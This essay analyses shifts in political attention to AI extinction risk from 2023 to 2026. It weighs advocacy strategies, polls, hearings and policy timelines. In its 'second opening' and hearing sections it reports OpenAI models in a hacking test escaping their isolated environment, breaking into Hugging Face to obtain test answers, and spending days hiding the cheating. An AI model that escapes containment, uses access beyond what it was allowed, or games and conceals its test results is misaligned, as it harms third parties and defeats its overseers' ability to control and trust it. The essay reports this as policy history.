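RAND denied that the money had affected its recommendations. Even if that is true, Open Philanthropy had paid for research on the subject that alarmed Romney, so his alarm was not independent of its grants.

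Signals from outside the movement are fewer and less dramatic. Monmouth's poll found a modest rise in worry since 2015. Hinton resigned for his own reasons, though researchers in the field had spent years developing the arguments that convinced him. A strategist who counted only such evidence in 2023 would still have concluded that something had changed, but would have been less sure how much.

### Levin's case for small gains

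In 2024 some strategists began to doubt whether the Overton window was a good guide to tactics. In *tlevin's shortform*, Trevor Levin thought that people working on AI safety policy relied on it too much. The model allows for a radical proposal to backfire and narrow the range of acceptable policies, but he thought people tend to forget this danger because nobody accidentally closes a window while trying to open it. He added that officials have little time, and that a group that proposes something extreme may damage its allies and its own milder ideas.

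Levin preferred the image of a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. A small success is hard to reverse and makes the next request smaller. Levin's model was the American farm lobby, which makes friends with everyone and gets over $10 billion a year in subsidies without ever making one enormous demand.

Levin's example from AI policy was the reporting rule in Biden's executive order. It gave a government office the legal authority to collect information about the most advanced models, and a later administration could expand that office instead of creating one. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation weakens the example more than the principle, because an order that one president can cancel was never hard to reverse. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's disclosure law are better examples of modest measures that have lasted.

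A reader with long experience in Washington disagreed about how Congress works, saying that it now passes few bills, and that these are either very large reforms or huge must-pass packages into which members insert many small proposals. The reader thought this favoured ambitious requests and could not think of anyone influential who had succeeded with small ones.

In another reply, Akash, who had compiled the list of hopeful articles in March 2023, reported asking between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None had complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. They disliked people who were badly informed, wasted their time or did not understand which committee had to approve what. However, these policymakers had agreed to a meeting and might have been too polite to call a guest's ideas extreme.

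Levin's counterexample was Yudkowsky's Time article, which proposed that countries be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people cite bombing data centres as an extreme policy, sometimes to show that the "doomers" wanted crazy things, and often to show that they were socially clumsy or did not understand politics. Akash thought the article had done more good than harm. Levin had asked for systematic research at the outset, but both sides argued from anecdotes.

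### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave nearly the opposite advice in 2025. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalled a dinner where he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

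Soares thought that people who sound ashamed of a belief teach listeners to find it shameful. His other evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. They had asked roughly seven national security professionals for comments, and five praised it strongly. He also acknowledged evidence on the other side, including that famous people he emailed without an introduction mostly did not reply and that most elected officials declined to comment.

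Soares also criticised SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares pointed to opponents of regulation such as Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from competitors. He thought they had taken the bill for regulation of an ordinary industry because its supporters had never told them otherwise. He admitted that the evidence fitted both views. He also described the bill as little more than a demand for annual safety reports, but it would also have required outside auditors and the ability to shut a model down.

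A reader asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the mild one. Soares answered that a bolder bill might well have been less likely to pass but would have improved the public debate. Another reader put the chance of disaster closer to 25 per cent than 90, and thought that at those odds it would be dishonest to demand a stop without specifying how, because some ways of stopping could make things worse.

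Soares also reports that members of Congress praised the book in private but that none would endorse it publicly, which weakens his claim that people were ready to hear the argument. The members evidently still expected public support for the argument to hurt them, so it was still outside the Overton window.

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour agreed with Soares that policy groups worried too much about respectability. Alfour, who had devised the advocacy group ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers, thought most lawmakers had never heard of extinction risk. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, offers some support for this. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent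 mentioned extinction or a comparable outcome. Fear of putting officials off also kept some groups silent. CeSIA's head described a joint submission that named no specific risk for this reason, although most of the roughly ten groups behind it had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI.

### Elmore on forgetting

Elmore argued in *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026) that people underestimate how far the window has moved because they misremember where they used to stand. Her theory is that people remember their position relative to others, as in "I was kinder than average", rather than what they believed. When they look back, they apply that relative position to today's standards and conclude that they always held today's views. Her main example was same-sex marriage, which almost no older person she knew had supported in 2000.

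She then compared 2026 with three years earlier, when she began campaigning for a pause and AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that the public did not care enough, that extinction was too strange a subject for politics, and that no government could stop technological progress. Since then, she wrote, Americans had come to rank AI danger above abortion and guns, Romney had called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority", and the government had used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced model.

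Each example is weaker than it sounds. An issue can outrank abortion and guns and still matter to few voters, and Gallup's category that includes AI never exceeded 1 per cent that year. Romney had left the Senate, so he could not lose an election over the statement. The export controls were forceful, but Elmore wrote her essay the day after the government imposed them, and the government lifted them after 19 days. The essay also treats the window as the range of "thinkable thoughts", which is broader than Overton's range of policies.

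Her point about memory is sensible, but people can also make the opposite error. A campaigner who remembers nobody being willing to discuss AI risk in 2022 forgets Hawking's warnings, or the sentence about artificial general intelligence in Britain's 2021 strategy. Only dated records protect well against both mistakes, which is a reason to trust polls and transcripts over Elmore's recollection of conversations in Berkeley.

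### Why attention fell in 2024 and 2025

Neither explanation of the rise easily accounts for the decline that followed. AI models improved throughout 2024 and 2025, and the movement had more organisations in Washington than before. Yet news coverage of AI policy emphasised risk much less, fewer Americans told YouGov that they feared extinction, and leaders talked about opportunity.

Many people blamed the fall in attention on competition with China. In 2025, for example, an interviewer asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 made such fears more vivid. But senators had already used the same argument against a pause in May 2023, when interest was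 rising, and they used it again in 2026. Rivalry with China is therefore a better explanation for why politicians rejected some policies than for why interest fell.

Industry opposition fits the timing better. Altman could safely ask for licensing in 2023 because no bill existed. AI companies later lobbied against SB 1047, which would have imposed real duties on them. This is Downs's third stage, in which people realize what a solution would require of them. Licensing also drew criticism from people who agreed on little else. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who works on AI's present harms, told Bordelon that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Vance later made a similar argument about regulation in general.

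The new governments changed how officials talked about AI, but they came to power too late to explain the whole decline. YouGov measured the lowest level of concern in its series in late 2024, before Trump took office, and news coverage had been emphasizing risk less and less since early that year.

The simplest explanation for the public's loss of interest is that nothing terrible had happened. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, mostly to write emails and do homework. On this view, public interest depends less on how capable AI is than on whether it visibly does something alarming. Soares similarly told readers of his essay that, in his experience, stories of an AI that cheated and then hid it persuaded officials at least as much as new abilities did.

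After the Paris summit, the EA Forum post *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* advised campaigners to stop relying on gradual coalition-building. The author expected the Overton window to move suddenly, most likely after an AI disaster, and wanted campaigners to have plans and staff ready.

### The second opening

The sudden shift came in 2026, without a disaster. It began in April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking abilities. CeSIA's head conceded that this had perhaps done more to raise political awareness of AI hacking than all civil society groups combined. It did less to raise awareness of other dangers, and ministerial staff still asked whether the whole thing was hype.

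*The current bottleneck is political will* also reported that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. That pace cannot have held for the whole period, because three and a half years would include more than seven doublings, enough to turn two members into more than 250. Either most of the growth came recently, or the doubling time is longer than reported.

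In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had deliberately reduced their usual safeguards. The models escaped from the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and reported that an AI agent was responsible before anyone knew whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

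Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before. Two days after the announcement, Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026) reported that the White House was following the case.

On 25 July Chris Leong wrote on the EA Forum that the hack had "blown the Overton Window right open" (Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*). Leong warned that this would not last forever, just as it had not after ChatGPT's launch, and that nobody knew how many more such opportunities would come. One reader replied that the hack was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another had found Reddit users who thought anyone who believed in the hack was falling for AI marketing. But the victim had reported the break-in first, which is hard to reconcile with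 the marketing theory.

Leong's date for the opening is debatable. Trump had signed his order on advanced models seven weeks earlier, and CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* connected that order to earlier worries about AI hacking. Elmore had announced a rapid shift in June. The incidents between April and July together probably explain the change better than any single one does.

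On 10 September, Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, writing that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He called the company's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings of existential risk in support (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His press releases in 2023 had emphasised elections and jobs.

His subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman, who had come to the Senate in 2023 to ask for regulation, declined to appear. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, about 700 took part in the attack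 on Hugging Face, and the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating.

Another witness was Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In his 2022 story about the future, the public forgot AI incidents as quickly as an oil spill, including one in which a medical AI hacked a large computing cluster. Schubert had objected that people would expect worse to follow. Ten weeks after a real AI system hacked a company, Hobbhahn told senators, "These are our warning shots." Schubert's prediction has been more accurate so far, though interest has continued partly because people like Hobbhahn worked to keep the hack from being forgotten.

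The hack is also better evidence than most of the 2023 signals because nobody in the movement produced it. The choice of witnesses was less independent, since METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project, whose director also testified, all work on catastrophic risk.

### Did the backlash come?

In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that if AI caused no catastrophe for many years, politicians who had raised the alarm would feel foolish and would not listen again. The political mood did turn in 2025, but Vance and Cruz mainly argued that regulation would help China or large companies, rather than that the warnings had proved false. They would probably have made the same argument even if nobody had mentioned extinction in 2023.

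No politician clearly suffered for warning about extinction, either. Blumenthal later sponsored a stricter testing bill with Hawley, and Romney repeated his warning in stronger terms. Voters removed Sunak's party from office, but AI was hardly an issue in that election.

The officials who asked CeSIA's head about hype and the Reddit users who dismissed the hack showed something like the predicted distrust. They mostly suspected AI companies, which have an obvious reason to make their products sound powerful. Ó hÉigeartaigh set his scenario in 2028, and it assumed that dangerous AI was still far off. The reader told him that AI would be too impressive for anyone to accuse the campaigners of crying wolf, and that prediction looks closer to right in 2026 than it did in 2025.

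### Was the second response faster?

If 2023 left behind people, proposals and institutions, governments should have reacted more quickly the second time. The dates give partial support.

| Response | First time, counted from GPT-4's release | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing | 63 days | 71 days after OpenAI's announcement |
| Voluntary pledge by companies at the White House | 129 days | 70 days after OpenAI's announcement |
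| Executive order | 230 days | About two months after Mythos |

The Senate was no quicker, partly because of its August recess. The White House was much quicker, but Trump's order was voluntary and therefore easier to write than Biden's. The result also depends on the starting point, since counting from ChatGPT's release adds 104 days to every figure in the first column. A break-in that had already happened also required a faster response than the release of a capable chatbot.

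The institutions provide more direct evidence. In its announcement, OpenAI used measurements by Britain's AI Security Institute to show how good its models had become at long hacking operations. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine how the models had behaved. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and both that center and Apollo Research had places at the Bletchley Park summit. In 2026, officials and companies could turn to testers with three years of experience. But ordinary security firms such as CrowdStrike, which would have existed without any summit, also helped.

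The preparation had gaps. According to one account from the Bletchley summit, the guests hardly discussed agents, perhaps because the agents of 2023 were so unimpressive. At the 2026 hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents companies had never made public. Biden's reporting rule might have given officials some of that information, but it had ended 20 months earlier.

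The senators also returned to familiar arguments. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that a slowdown would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley proposed that companies pay for the damage their systems cause ("if you break it, you pay for it"), which he had wanted since 2023. He no longer had to explain what kind of damage he meant, but he still lacked the votes to pass the proposal.
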